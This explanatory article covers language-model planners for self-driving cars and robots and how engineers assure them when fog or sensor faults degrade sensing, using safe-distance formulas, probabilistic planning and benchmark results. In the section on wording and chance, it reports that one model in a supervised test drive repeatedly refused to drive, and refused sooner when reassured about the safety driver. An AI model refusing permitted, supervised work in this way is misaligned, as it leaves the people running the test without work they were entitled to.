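# Language-model planners in autonomous driving and robotics: assuring them when sensing is degraded

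## What is a language-model planner, and what does it mean to assure one?

A language-model planner is a language model, or a model developed from one, that chooses what a self-driving car or robot does next. Its choice may be a manoeuvre (yield, change lane), a subtask (pick up the cup) or a trajectory, which is a path with a time for each point on it. A language model is a neural network that has learnt the patterns of language by predicting words across a very large body of text. On its own it handles only text, and Fourati, Jaafar and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation models for autonomous driving*, call it "blind" to images. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images as well as text and answers in text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM trained further to output trajectories or robot movements.

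The older kind of planner, here called a conventional planner, uses an explicit model of the scene and picks an action by explicit rules, search or optimisation. Engineers can read and check the rules, but the planner can go wrong in scenes that nobody wrote a rule for. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the American robotaxi company Waymo, gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead with a clear lane past it. A planner that considered only free space would treat the lane as open, whereas a model with some general knowledge of the world can suggest turning round.

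Every planner depends on sensor data, which fog, glare, dirt or a failed camera can degrade. Assuring a planner means justifying confidence that it is acceptably safe in a stated use, which for road driving includes bad weather.

### From the sensor to the brakes

A car is on a motorway, 30 metres behind a truck, as fog thickens. Most driving software divides the work into stages. *VLMPlanner* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists perception, then prediction, then planning. A controller comes last.

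A camera measures brightness and colour at each pixel. Lidar times the return of laser pulses to locate points in three dimensions. Radar uses radio waves and also measures speed. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), it works through the heavy rain, fog and dust that obscure a camera's view. Perception reduces these measurements to a short list of objects, such as a truck 30 metres ahead in the same lane, moving at 20 metres a second. Prediction adds where the truck will probably be over the next few seconds. The planner uses the list, the forecast, the map and the route to produce a trajectory, which the controller converts into steering angles and brake pressure many times a second.

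Each stage passes on far less information than it receives, and information about the fog is lost early. Unless perception attaches some estimate of uncertainty to the truck's position, the planner receives the same "30 metres" in fog as in sunshine.

A simple conventional planner shows how much hangs on that number. The Intelligent Driver Model, one of the baselines that Wang, Kaufeld and Betz (2024), in *DualAD*, use, sets the car's acceleration along its path by the formula

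$$\text{acceleration} = a\,(1 - F - G), \qquad F = (v/v_0)^{\delta}, \qquad G = (s^*/s)^2$$

where $F$ grows as the car nears its target speed and $G$ grows as the gap closes. Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ the speed it aims for, $s$ the gap to the vehicle ahead, $s^*$ the safety distance, $a$ the acceleration limit and $\delta$ an exponent that engineers choose by hand. Suppose the car is doing 80% of its target speed, the exponent is 4, and the safety distance equals the true gap of 30 metres. The formula gives $-0.41a$, and the car brakes. Now suppose that fog leads perception to report 60 metres. The formula gives $+0.34a$, and the car speeds up towards a truck 30 metres away. The arithmetic is correct both times. The controller will not put the mistake right either, since its job is to follow the trajectory. Wang, Li and Zhao (2026), in *Recent Advances in Autonomous Driving Safety*,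 discuss this as error propagation between modules, and name redundant sensors and formal verification (mathematical proof about a system's behaviour) as ways to limit it.

A robot arm fetching a cup follows much the same steps. A camera above the table captures an image, often with a depth for each pixel. Perception returns the cup's position and the direction of its handle. The planner splits the order into subtasks (reach, grasp, lift, carry) and works out joint angles over time for each, and motor controllers turn the angles into electric currents. The gripper often blocks the camera's view of the cup just as it closes. Unlike a car on a motorway, an arm can usually stop where it is without doing harm. An exception is an arm holding hot coffee over somebody's lap.

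### Three places for the language model

A language model can be used at different points in this chain. What a safety argument has to cover depends on the model's inputs and outputs.

A text planner never receives an image. It reads a written description of the scene and picks a manoeuvre or subtask. In DualAD, a research system from the Technical University of Munich, rule-based software first turns the list of tracked objects into sentences. A vehicle becomes an entry with its size, speed and orientation and a position such as "29.8 meters ahead and directly in line with the ego", the ego being the car itself. The language model reads these entries and returns a suggested speed limit between 0 and 15 metres a second. A rule-based planner works out the path, and the car takes the lower of the two speeds:

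$$v = \min(v_{\text{model}},\ v_{\text{rule}})$$

So the model can slow the car down but never speed it up. This restriction helps with safety but doesn't guarantee it, since braking hard on a foggy motorway is also dangerous.

Wang and colleagues tested DualAD in closed-loop simulation, where the car's actions change what it encounters next. They used the 55 scenes on which the Intelligent Driver Model had scored worst. With traffic that reacted to the car, adding the language model raised a weak planner's score from 39.8 to 57.3 out of 100, but a strong planner's only from 77.8 to 77.9. When the traffic replayed a recording instead, the strong planner's score fell from 78.8 to 75.6. The benefit seems to depend largely on how poor the underlying planner is. Fog would affect the language model only through wrong numbers in its input. The entries have no field for visibility or uncertainty,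 so a false "60 meters ahead" would look the same as a correct one.

Inner Monologue, a 2022 Google research system, is a closely related example from robotics. Its language model received written reports of which objects were present and whether the last step had succeeded, and chose the robot's next skill from a set that engineers had prepared.

Tang and colleagues think that such descriptions throw away too much. A large puddle, a cyclist's hand signal or a lane that changes direction with the time of day may have no entry in a list of objects, but all of them show in a photograph. Their answer is an advising VLM: the model reads camera images and guides a faster planner, which still produces the trajectory. In VLMPlanner the guidance is not a sentence. The fast planner receives numbers from the VLM's last internal layer. A separate gate rates the complexity of the scene and sets how often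 the slow VLM runs, and one version of the gate does this partly by counting nearby vehicles and pedestrians. In fog that count could fall because detections fail, and the VLM would then run less often just when the scene had become harder. (This follows from the design; it is not a result that Tang and colleagues report.)

Waymo's robotaxis use a similar arrangement on public roads. A driving VLM, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, receives camera data and supplies what the company calls "hints". A fast encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data. Both feed a decoder that generates trajectories, and a separate layer checks each one. Waymo limits the VLM to this role because, in its experience, VLMs on their own are too slow for real-time control and lack enough spatial awareness.

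In both of these systems the fast planner is itself a learned network, so neither is a pure case of a VLM advising a conventional planner. Wang and colleagues describe a purer case, earlier work in which a VLM identified the weather and traffic signs and suggested a speed limit, without taking moving road users into account. Another is ReKep, a 2024 robotics research system from Stanford, in which a VLM writes geometric constraints on numbered points in an image, such as keeping the spout above the cup, and an optimiser then computes the arm's motion.

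A VLA has the most direct role, because it outputs the trajectory or motor action itself. An early driving example is EMMA, a 2024 Waymo research model. It takes a command such as "turn left", the car's past motion and camera images, and outputs a series of future waypoints (Vanhoucke, *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*). EMMA did not use lidar or radar, and Waymo's *Introducing EMMA* (2024) listed their absence among the obstacles to safe driving. A current example is NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super, which outputs a trajectory and a written reasoning trace. NVIDIA says the trace helps show whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action. The model also outputs named manoeuvres such as yielding and stopping, according to Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis*.

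A model labelled "VLA" may not produce a chain of written reasoning to inspect. The Chinese carmaker XPENG (2026) says its VLA 2.0 goes straight from vision to action, without the translation into language that earlier VLAs performed. XPENG is putting the same model into its humanoid robot, IRON, where it handles real-time responses while a slower vision-language planner above it breaks objectives into tasks (XPENG, 2026). IRON therefore contains two different kinds of language-model planner.

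### Which of these the public can use

Waymo carries passengers with nobody at the wheel, and by August 2026 it had counted more than 200 million fully autonomous miles. This is Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation, meaning the car needs no human driver within stated conditions. At Level 2, a human must watch the road and take over when necessary.

The VLAs on sale are Level 2 products. XPENG began its roll-out in March 2026 (XPENG, *AI Transforms the World*, 2026), and its disclaimer calls VLA 2.0 "a supervised intelligent driving system". Li Auto, another Chinese carmaker, operates on a larger scale. Its chief executive said on 1 October 2026 that Mach VLA 2.0 had gone out to nearly one million cars (IT之家, *理想汽车 9 月交付新车 31817 辆，历史累计交付量突破 183 万辆*, 2026). The release notes in IT之家's *理想汽车 OTA 8.7.0 开启推送* list Li Auto's VLA functions under driver assistance. They also describe a new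 feature that makes the car ask "left or right?" when a driver says "go to the next lane".

It is less clear whether NVIDIA intends Alpamayo itself to run in the car. Its driving software runs two systems in parallel, an end-to-end AI system and a safety-certified system of classical design, and NVIDIA places Alpamayo in the first. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Aligns Open Reasoning Models and DRIVE Hyperion* reports instead that the company offers Alpamayo as a large "teacher" model, which carmakers distil by training a smaller "student" model to imitate it, so that the result fits in a vehicle. Probably both are true, and the car runs a smaller model distilled from Alpamayo. In July 2026 NVIDIA was still saying that the American launch, in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, would come "later this year".

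Waymo distils its models too. XPENG plans to send a distilled VLA to older cars from December 2026, according to IT之家's *小鹏第二代 VLA Lite 蒸馏版 12 月开启双 Orin-X 车型首批推送，能力对齐单图灵 Max* (2026). Anyone assuring such a car has to check whether the test results are for the teacher model or the distilled student.

DualAD, VLMPlanner, EMMA, Inner Monologue and ReKep are research only. IRON is between research and deployment. XPENG intends to start training it as a shop assistant in early 2027 and to release it publicly in the second quarter. Nearly all of these deployment claims come from the companies themselves. The one service here that runs without a driver keeps its VLM in an advisory role, while the cars that let a VLA choose the trajectory still require a human supervisor. Fog that degrades the car's sensing also limits what that supervisor can see.

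### What degraded sensing takes away

Degraded sensing is sensor input that carries less information, or wrong information, because of weather, light, dirt, obstruction or failure. Different kinds of degradation cause different problems.

| Kind | Behind the truck | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Grain in the camera image at dusk; stray lidar points from fog droplets | Fine detail, with small and distant objects going first |
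| Loss of contrast | Fog, low sun in the lens, darkness | The difference between an object and its background, and with it many cues to distance |
| Occlusion | The truck hides a stationary car in front of it; mud covers part of the lens | Everything behind the obstruction, while the rest of the image stays sharp |
| Loss of a sensor | The front camera cuts out | A whole field of view, or a whole type of measurement such as colour |
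| Stale or conflicting data | An image arrives half a second late; radar gives 30 metres and the camera 60 | The assurance that the data describe the present, or that any one reading is right |

Researchers added noise to the camera images of an earlier NVIDIA model, Alpamayo R1, to find out how its plans change. Stale data is easy to underestimate because each image may look perfect. If the image is half a second late, a car travelling at 25 metres a second has moved 12.5 metres since it was taken.

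How much sensing a car loses in fog depends on its sensors. XPENG's system uses 11 cameras and three radars but no lidar, according to MotorBox's *Ho provato Xpeng P7 con VLA 2.0 in Cina*. Li Auto's MindVLA-o1 combines cameras with lidar, Internet Info Agency (2026) reports. One sensor can't fully replace another. Radar may still detect a truck in fog, but Waymo says its system uses cameras to read street signs and the colours of traffic lights. Waymo also describes its driving VLM as working from camera data, while its fast encoder also uses lidar and radar, so dense fog would presumably degrade the VLM's output before the encoder's.

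When something blocks its view, a planner can move to get new sensor data or infer what is hidden. Response.jp's *自動運転AI「Alpamayo」を体験、考えて走るAIの実力…GTC 2026* (2026) describes both, from a 40-minute ride in a CLA with NVIDIA staff on board. Where parked cars blocked the view at a junction, the car stopped and then crept forward until its sensors had a line of sight. The staff explained that where a tree hides a stop sign, the system infers from the road markings and the shape of the junction that it should probably stop. This inference relies on what is usual at such places, so it helps most of the time but misleads when a junction is atypical, and its output may look no different from an observation.

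### The vocabulary of assurance

Assurance is justified confidence, backed by argument and evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Engineers divide the work into verification, which checks a system against its written specification, and validation, which checks that a system built to that specification is safe where people will use it, such as in traffic or in a kitchen. Suppose the specification requires a car to stay two seconds behind the vehicle in front. An engineer may verify that the planner does this whenever it is given a correct list of objects. If fog makes the list wrong, the car can still hit the vehicle in front, and the system then fails validation even though the verification result still holds.

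A safety case gathers such results into one structured argument. Its main claim might be that the car is acceptably safe on motorways when visibility exceeds 100 metres. Smaller claims support it: perception finds a truck early enough at that visibility, the planner then brakes, and the software detects when visibility falls below the limit. Each claim needs evidence from tests, proofs or road records. Safety standards set out what a developer has to show.

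The motorway and the 100 metres belong to the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. The developer declares the ODD and can extend it by editing a document. Distribution shift is a difference between the scenes a system meets in use and those on which its makers trained or tested it. A foggy motorway can be inside the ODD and still resemble nothing in the training set, particularly if the fog coincides with a scratched lens and an unusual trailer. Extending the data to cover such scenes takes a great deal of driving in fog.

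The state in which the sensors work at a given moment, such as clear daylight, dense fog or one camera lost, is the observation condition. A single risk figure for the whole domain is an average over these conditions,

$$R = \sum_{o} p(o)\, r(o)$$

where $p(o)$ is the share of driving that takes place in condition $o$ and $r(o)$ is the crash rate in it. Suppose that dense fog makes up 0.5% of the driving and that the crash rate in fog is 100 times the rate in all other conditions. Fog then accounts for a third of all crashes, yet the overall rate is only about one and a half times the rate outside fog. An engineer who has only the overall figure cannot recover the rate in fog from it.

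## How are conventional planners assured when their sensors are imperfect?

Engineers can split the safety argument for a conventional planner into two parts, which together are called an assume-guarantee argument. The first is a proof that the planner keeps the car at a safe distance if perception errors stay below a stated bound. The second is evidence that the errors do stay below that bound. Fog can push the errors above the bound, and then the proof is still valid but no longer applies to the car.

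### A provably safe following distance

The best-known rules of this kind are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, set them out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in one, since a car with traffic on every side can't stop its neighbours from driving into it.

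Each RSS rule is a pair, as Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains. One part is a condition that software can check at this moment. The other is a response that avoids a collision, provided the car begins it while the condition still holds. For a car that follows another in the same lane, the condition is that the gap exceeds

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}\right)$$

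and the response is to brake. Here $v_r$ is the speed of the rear car, $v_f$ the speed of the front vehicle and $\rho$ the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate by up to $a$ during the response time and afterwards brakes at a rate of at least $b$. The hardest braking that the rule expects from the front vehicle is $B$, which is larger than $b$. The first two terms give the distance that the rear car covers before it reacts, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the distance that the front vehicle covers while it stops.

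Suppose the car and the truck from the previous section are both travelling at 20 metres a second. Hasuo cites example values of 0.3 seconds for $\rho$, and 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared for $a$, $b$ and $B$. The safe distance is then 6.0 + 0.1 + 53.0 − 25.0, or about 34 metres. If the truck is 30 metres ahead, it is already too close, and the car should have begun to brake when the gap fell to 34 metres. But if fog causes the perception system to estimate the gap at 60 metres, that is 26 metres more than the rule requires, so the car doesn't brake.

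The proof covers the worst case, in which the truck brakes as hard as it can and the car accelerates for its whole response time before braking at only $b$. Because $b$ is smaller than $B$, the gap is smallest either at the start or once both vehicles have stopped, so checking those two moments is enough. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves the same-lane rules in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with physical motion. Its method also extends the proof from the mathematical model to compiled code.

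All of this also assumes that the truck will not brake harder than $B$. A larger $B$ covers more cases but lengthens the gap. With an infinite $B$, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and traffic would hardly move. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such values. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) reports that IEEE 2846, an industry standard from 2022, now formalises assumptions about what other road users may reasonably do. The car's own sensors need a separate assumption.

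### Adding a margin for sensor error

Suppose the reported gap $\hat d$ is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ metres. The true gap is then at least $\hat d - \varepsilon$, so the car stays safe if it keeps to

$$\hat d > d_{\min} + \varepsilon$$

At 20 metres a second, an error bound of 3 metres raises the required distance reading from 34 to 37 metres. To cover the 30-metre error in the fog example, the car would need a reading of 64 metres, more than three seconds behind the truck, and other drivers would keep moving into the gap.

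Speed readings, like distance readings, need an error bound. If perception reports the truck's speed as 20 metres a second when it is 18, the truck will stop in less distance than the formula allows for, so the safe gap is nearly 5 metres longer than the one calculated.

Kobayashi, Salay and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty*, turn the idea into a general method of choosing an action that is safe for every true state compatible with the reading. In their example, a heater must keep a pool between 30 and 40°C using a thermometer that may be off by 3 degrees. At a reading of 29, a controller that ignored the error might add 11 degrees, which would bring the water to 43 if it was really at 32. The corrected controller adds between 4 and 8 degrees, which is safe for any true temperature from 26 to 32. If the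 thermometer could be off by more than 5 degrees, no adjustment would be safe for every possible temperature, because the possible temperatures would span more than the permitted 10 degrees. The team's software detects such cases, and the designer then has to buy a better sensor or relax the safety requirement.

Even a small $\varepsilon$ may be too large if the error is in the wrong direction. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 30 metres a second with a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. A position error of 5 metres is only about 3% of the distance, but if it is sideways, it can make a vehicle in the car's lane appear to be on the roadside. The car must start braking at 3 metres per second squared if the vehicle is in its lane, but need not brake hard if the vehicle is on the roadside. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore measure sideways errors relative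 to the lane.

### Driving no faster than the car can see

The following rule needs a vehicle to follow. In fog the worry is often a stationary car that perception hasn't found yet. Setting the front vehicle's speed to zero in the RSS formula, and ruling out acceleration during the response time, leaves a much shorter rule:

$$v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le d$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed and $d$ is how far it can see. The car must be able to react and stop within that distance. Solving for $v$ gives the highest permitted speed. The values in the table are based on a response time of one second and braking of 6 metres per second squared on a good surface or 3 on a slippery one.

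| Visibility | Top speed, good surface | Top speed, slippery surface |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 105 km/h | 78 km/h |
| 50 m | 69 km/h | 52 km/h |
| 30 m | 50 km/h | 39 km/h |

Halving the visibility cuts the allowed speed by about a third. On a single-track road, an oncoming car also needs room to stop. If both cars follow this rule, each can count on only half the visible distance, so 100 metres of visibility allows 69 km/h.

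The planner's response to fog is therefore explicit. A reviewer can enter 50 metres, get a maximum speed of 69 km/h, and search the driving logs for any time the car exceeded it. Exceeding it would be a software fault, whether or not anything was in the road.

The check is only as accurate as the value of $d$, which should be the distance at which perception reliably detects the obstacle in question. That distance will be shorter for a dark tyre on the road than for a truck. If the software takes visibility to be 100 metres when it is really 50, a car doing the permitted 105 km/h covers 29 of the 50 metres before it starts to brake for a stationary vehicle, and hits it at about 88 km/h.

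RSS relaxes the rule in moving traffic. At 30 metres a second, even very hard braking of 10 metres per second squared takes 45 metres, and cars on busy motorways often follow more closely than that. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that a car can't allow for a stopped vehicle hidden in front of every car it follows, so they let it assume that the driver ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is there. They accept that this assumption may fail. It is probably weakest in fog, when the driver ahead may also be going too fast to stop within the distance they can see.

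### Planning with probabilities

A fixed bound treats every error within it alike, however unlikely. The more principled treatment of uncertain sensing is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It is a model in which the planner never knows the true state of the scene and keeps a belief instead, meaning a probability for each possible state. After each action $u$ and sensor reading $z$, the planner updates its belief $\beta$ by Bayes' rule:

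$$\beta'(s') \propto P(z \mid s')\sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, u)\,\beta(s)$$

The sum predicts how the scene changes from state $s$ to state $s'$. The factor $P(z \mid s')$ is the probability of the reading if the scene is in state $s'$, and it depends on the fog.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a stopped car lies 70 metres ahead, and the perception system detects nothing. In clear weather it would detect such a car 99% of the time, so the empty reading reduces the chance to 0.02%. In fog it would detect the car only 40% of the time, so the chance falls only to 1.2%, about 60 times as high as in clear weather. If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as slowing down, the expected harm from carrying on is 0.2 in clear weather and 12 in fog, compared with 1 for slowing down. A planner that minimises expected harm therefore slows down in fog but not in clear weather, without any special rule for fog.

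A POMDP planner can also work out whether gaining more information is worth the delay. For example, creeping forward at a blocked junction, as the Mercedes did in the Alpamayo demonstration, takes a few seconds but reduces uncertainty.

Planning with beliefs is limited by computation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe each nearby vehicle by six numbers: its position, speed and acceleration, both along the road and across it. Even if each number is rounded to one of ten values, one vehicle has a million possible states and three vehicles have $10^{18}$. That is too many even for a planner that knows the exact state, and a belief must include a probability for each one. Looking ahead multiplies the work, because ten possible actions and ten possible readings at each step produce ten billion branches after five steps.

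Practical planners therefore approximate, commonly by following a limited sample of possible scenes, but the sample can miss the rare scene that matters. With 50 random samples and a 1.2% chance of a stopped car, there is about a 55% chance that no sample contains the car. Designers can include more of the dangerous scenes if they know which ones those are.

Even an exact solution would not give the kind of guarantee that RSS gives. A POMDP solution minimises average cost, so it will allow a small chance of a collision if avoiding it would raise that average. The POMDP also needs the 40% detection rate as an input, and someone has to measure that rate in fog.

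### Where the error bound comes from

Modern cars usually use a neural network for perception, even when the planner is a set of rules. Hasuo identifies such networks as a big source of uncertainty in the values that RSS conditions use. For the most part, nobody has proved a bound on their errors. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) says that engineers lack the means to get strong evidence that a machine-learned component will always work as intended. It recommends making other, redundant channels responsible for safety. A network can also estimate its own uncertainty, but *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that although such estimates can flag doubtful outputs, they provide no deterministic guarantee.

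A test set can support a weaker claim, such as an error below $\varepsilon$ in 99.9% of images. Like the overall crash rate in the previous section, this figure is an average. If 0.5% of the images contain fog, the error could exceed $\varepsilon$ in a fifth of the foggy images and the 99.9% figure could still hold. An assume-guarantee argument for fog therefore needs an error bound measured on foggy images.

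Assurance also depends on which perception errors the engineers count. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) treats perception as a form of measurement and uses its uncertainty to define safety requirements. Salay and others later extended RSS to uncertain perception, and *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a test based on that work. The tester compares the actions the planner would allow given the system's own perception with those it would allow given a reference description of the scene. Any action allowed only under the system's own perception is potentially dangerous. "Speed up" would be such an action if the system reported the truck at 60 metres instead of 30. A 5-metre error in the position of a car parked well off the road might add no such actions.

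A missed object is worse than a wrong distance, because the margin $\varepsilon$ applies only to objects that perception has detected. If perception misses the truck, the planner can follow every rule and still drive into it. The sight-distance rule gives some protection because it limits speed before anything appears, but it also assumes that perception will detect the truck once it comes within $d$.

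Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues try to deal with missed objects through redundancy. In their scheme three perception subsystems, each using a different technology, vote on whether the situation is dangerous. If each one wrongly misses a danger, or wrongly reports one, with probability at most $p$ per hour for each kind of error, the majority is wrong with probability at most

$$6\,c\,p^2$$

where $c$ measures how far the errors coincide and equals 1 if they are independent. Their target is one safety-critical mistake in a billion hours. Testing a single system to that standard would take about a billion hours of driving. With three independent subsystems, $p$ can be about one in 100,000, and each subsystem needs only something like 100,000 hours of data.

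The saving depends on $c$, and weather can raise it a great deal. Suppose that two subsystems each miss a danger once in 100,000 hours in clear weather and once in 100 hours in fog, and that fog makes up 0.5% of driving. Let their errors be completely independent within each kind of weather. Over all driving, the two still miss together about 140 times as often as their average rates would suggest, because most of the misses fall in the same foggy hours. (The figures are invented, but the effect appears whenever a condition makes several sensors worse at once.)

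Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect cameras to miss objects in fog and lidar to report ghosts, which are false detections caused by reflections from particles in the air, so the two sensors would seldom make the same mistake. They also expect the affected subsystems to signal that the car should drive slowly. Both points are plausible, but they are based on reasoning rather than measurements. The first doesn't help a car without lidar, and the second requires the subsystem to detect that fog is affecting it.

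Hasuo points out that RSS also needs a separate rule and proof for each kind of scene, such as following, merging or crossing, and that the number of scenes is huge. Proving that a complete driving system obeys the rules is even harder, which is one reason engineers often use RSS as a separate checker on a more complex planner.

### How planners without language models cope with unfamiliar conditions

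A planner with readable rules can still drive badly. In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five planners in closed-loop simulation, none of them a language-model planner. One, PDM-Closed, is rule-based and sets its speed with the Intelligent Driver Model, the formula from the previous section. Three learnt mainly by imitating human drivers. The fifth, CaRL, learnt by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error, in simulation.

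The first test ran the planners, which had been developed on data from the United States and Singapore, on 1,182 scenes from new locations in four German cities and San Francisco. Many of the scenes were crowded with pedestrians and cyclists. The second test added noise to the car's acceleration and steering commands. The noise was either random and independent at every step, or it drifted, pushing the car the same way for about half a second. The scores below are out of 100 and were measured with the other traffic replaying a recording.

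| Planner | Method | Familiar places | New places | Familiar places, strong drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 48.1 | 70.5 |
| PLUTO | Imitation, with rules added | 92.9 | 36.7 | 63.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 37.5 | 52.9 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.3 | 34.0 | 42.7 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 72.6 | 87.1 |

In familiar places, four of the five planners scored within about four points of one another. In new places, the rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, lost nearly half its score, mostly because it made only about 50% as much progress as the human driver, against 83% for CaRL. Canevaro and colleagues describe this as failing conservatively. That is fair compared with the imitation planners, the worst of which caused a collision in 21% of the scenes. But PDM-Closed still caused a collision in about 11% of them, the same as CaRL, and no RSS-style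 proof covers its behaviour in these scenes.

None of this measures degraded sensing. The rule-based planner lost half its score even though its input was nearly ideal. The benchmark disturbs actuation but gives the planners a list of objects directly, without using cameras. The new scenes come from drone recordings without occlusion, so their lists are more complete than a car's own sensors could produce.

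The drift result may carry over to sensing, though. PDM-Closed scored 76.5 with strong independent noise and 70.5 with strong drifting noise, even though the drifting noise, by its formula, is typically only about half as large. A planner can correct a brief disturbance at the next step, but the effects of a lasting one accumulate. Fog can similarly bias distance readings in the same direction over many consecutive images. Testing whether this affects planners in the same way would require corrupting the object list, by stretching distances and deleting pedestrians, and rerunning the same scenes.

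## What makes a language-model planner harder to assure than a conventional one?

The safe-distance proof works because an engineer can write down every quantity in it, including the sensor error $\varepsilon$ and the response time $\rho$. With a language-model planner, some of those quantities are unknown and others change from one run to the next. Several of the differences below apply to any large neural network that plans, so a carmaker would not avoid them by choosing one without language.

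| Difference | Assurance step that it breaks | Specific to language models? |
|---|---|---|
| No stated bound on input error | Adding a margin for sensor error | No; it affects any network that plans from images |
| Knowledge from training text fills gaps in the sensing | Tracing a decision back to an observation | Mostly; other networks also learn what is usual, but from driving data |
| Sensitivity to wording | Checking behaviour against a specification | Yes |
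| Sampled outputs | Repeating a test and getting the same result | Partly; some other planners also start from random numbers |
| Training data that the carmaker can't inspect | Showing that the training covered the ODD | Mostly; it comes from building on a general-purpose model |
| Replacement of the model by its supplier | Keeping the evidence tied to the version in use | Partly; any bought-in component can change, but a remote model can change overnight |
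| Long and variable response times | Fixing a value for $\rho$ | Slowness is shared; variation with the amount of text is specific |

### Missing error bounds and unstated expectations

A conventional planner can allow for a 3-metre error in a distance reading by keeping 3 metres further back, but a VLA has no distance reading to which an engineer could add that margin. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* that NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, also known as Alpamayo R1, takes in four recent images from each of four cameras, the car's recent path and a text prompt, and outputs 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature covering the next 6.4 seconds. An engineer could state a bound on the error in each pixel, but it would not separate harmless errors from dangerous ones. Light fog alters nearly every pixel and may leave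 the right plan unchanged, while a smear of mud that hides a pedestrian alters only a few pixels.

A text planner such as DualAD receives distances, so engineers can bound its input. But no formula gives the change in suggested speed when "30 meters" becomes "33 meters", so they would have to find it by testing.

The POMDP planner in the previous section also relied on more than sensor data. It started from a 2% chance of a stopped car ahead, and an engineer can ask where that figure came from, compare it with road data and change it. A language model has learned similar expectations from text and pictures, but nobody can look up the figure it uses. These expectations are a large part of the reason for using such a model, because they let it treat a burning vehicle as more than an obstacle with free space beside it. They also influence the plan when the sensors provide very little information.

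This makes a correct stop at a hidden stop sign, as in the Alpamayo example, hard to interpret. The test log records a pass whether the model detected a trace of the sign or guessed from the junction. To tell the two apart, a tester needs unusual scenes, such as the same junction without a sign. These tests matter because vision-language models can answer confidently even when the image contains no evidence for the answer. Networks trained only on driving make similar guesses, but their makers have the recordings used to train them.

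### Wording and chance

A language model may respond differently to two instructions that mean the same thing, even though they would be equivalent in a specification. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) let four general-purpose models drive a real Toyota Corolla around a course of cones at low speed, with a safety driver's foot over the brake. During development, GPT-6 Astra often refused to drive, while GPT-5.6 Sol drove with the same prompts and tools. Astra's refusals depended on how explicitly and how often the prompt and tool outputs stressed that the car was real. Reassuring it about the safety driver made it refuse sooner. With the final prompt and interface, every model drove on every attempt, and Astra was the only one to finish the course. The team had changed several things at once, so it is not known which mattered most.

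A carmaker can freeze its prompt and test that one version, which removes much of the problem, though it has less control over what passengers say. The prompt then becomes safety-related software. If an engineer changes DualAD's phrase "directly in line with the ego" to "straight ahead", the old test results may no longer apply.

A language-model planner can also produce different plans when run twice on the same scene. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and software usually draws one at random using those probabilities. Jeon and colleagues describe another source of randomness in Alpamayo, which starts from a random sequence of actions and refines it in ten rounds.

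If one plan in 100 is dangerous, the probability that 100 runs of a scene will all pass is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. It takes roughly 300 runs without a dangerous plan to be 95% confident that the rate of dangerous plans is below 1%, and those runs cover only one scene in one observation condition.

Engineers can remove the variation by fixing the random numbers or always taking the most probable token. Some models may not vary in the first place. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran four large driving models repeatedly on a single frame. Two produced identical plans every time, while another's plans differed by about 0.2 metres. Repeatable output makes a failure easier to reproduce, but it gives less protection on the road, where each image differs slightly from the last and may lead to a different plan.

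### Upstream and downstream assurance

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026), from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, divides the assurance of a language-model planner between the upstream laboratory that develops a general-purpose model and the downstream carmaker that puts it into a particular vehicle. The carmaker is responsible for the car's safety but has no control over the training data or training decisions.

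Engineers normally assure a purpose-built network by following the evidence from data collection to testing. They can count the hours of fog in the training set and keep the test scenes out of it. A carmaker usually can't do either for a general-purpose language model, which is trained on web-scale data. If the model drives well through a published fog scene, the carmaker may not be able to rule out that the scene was in the training data.

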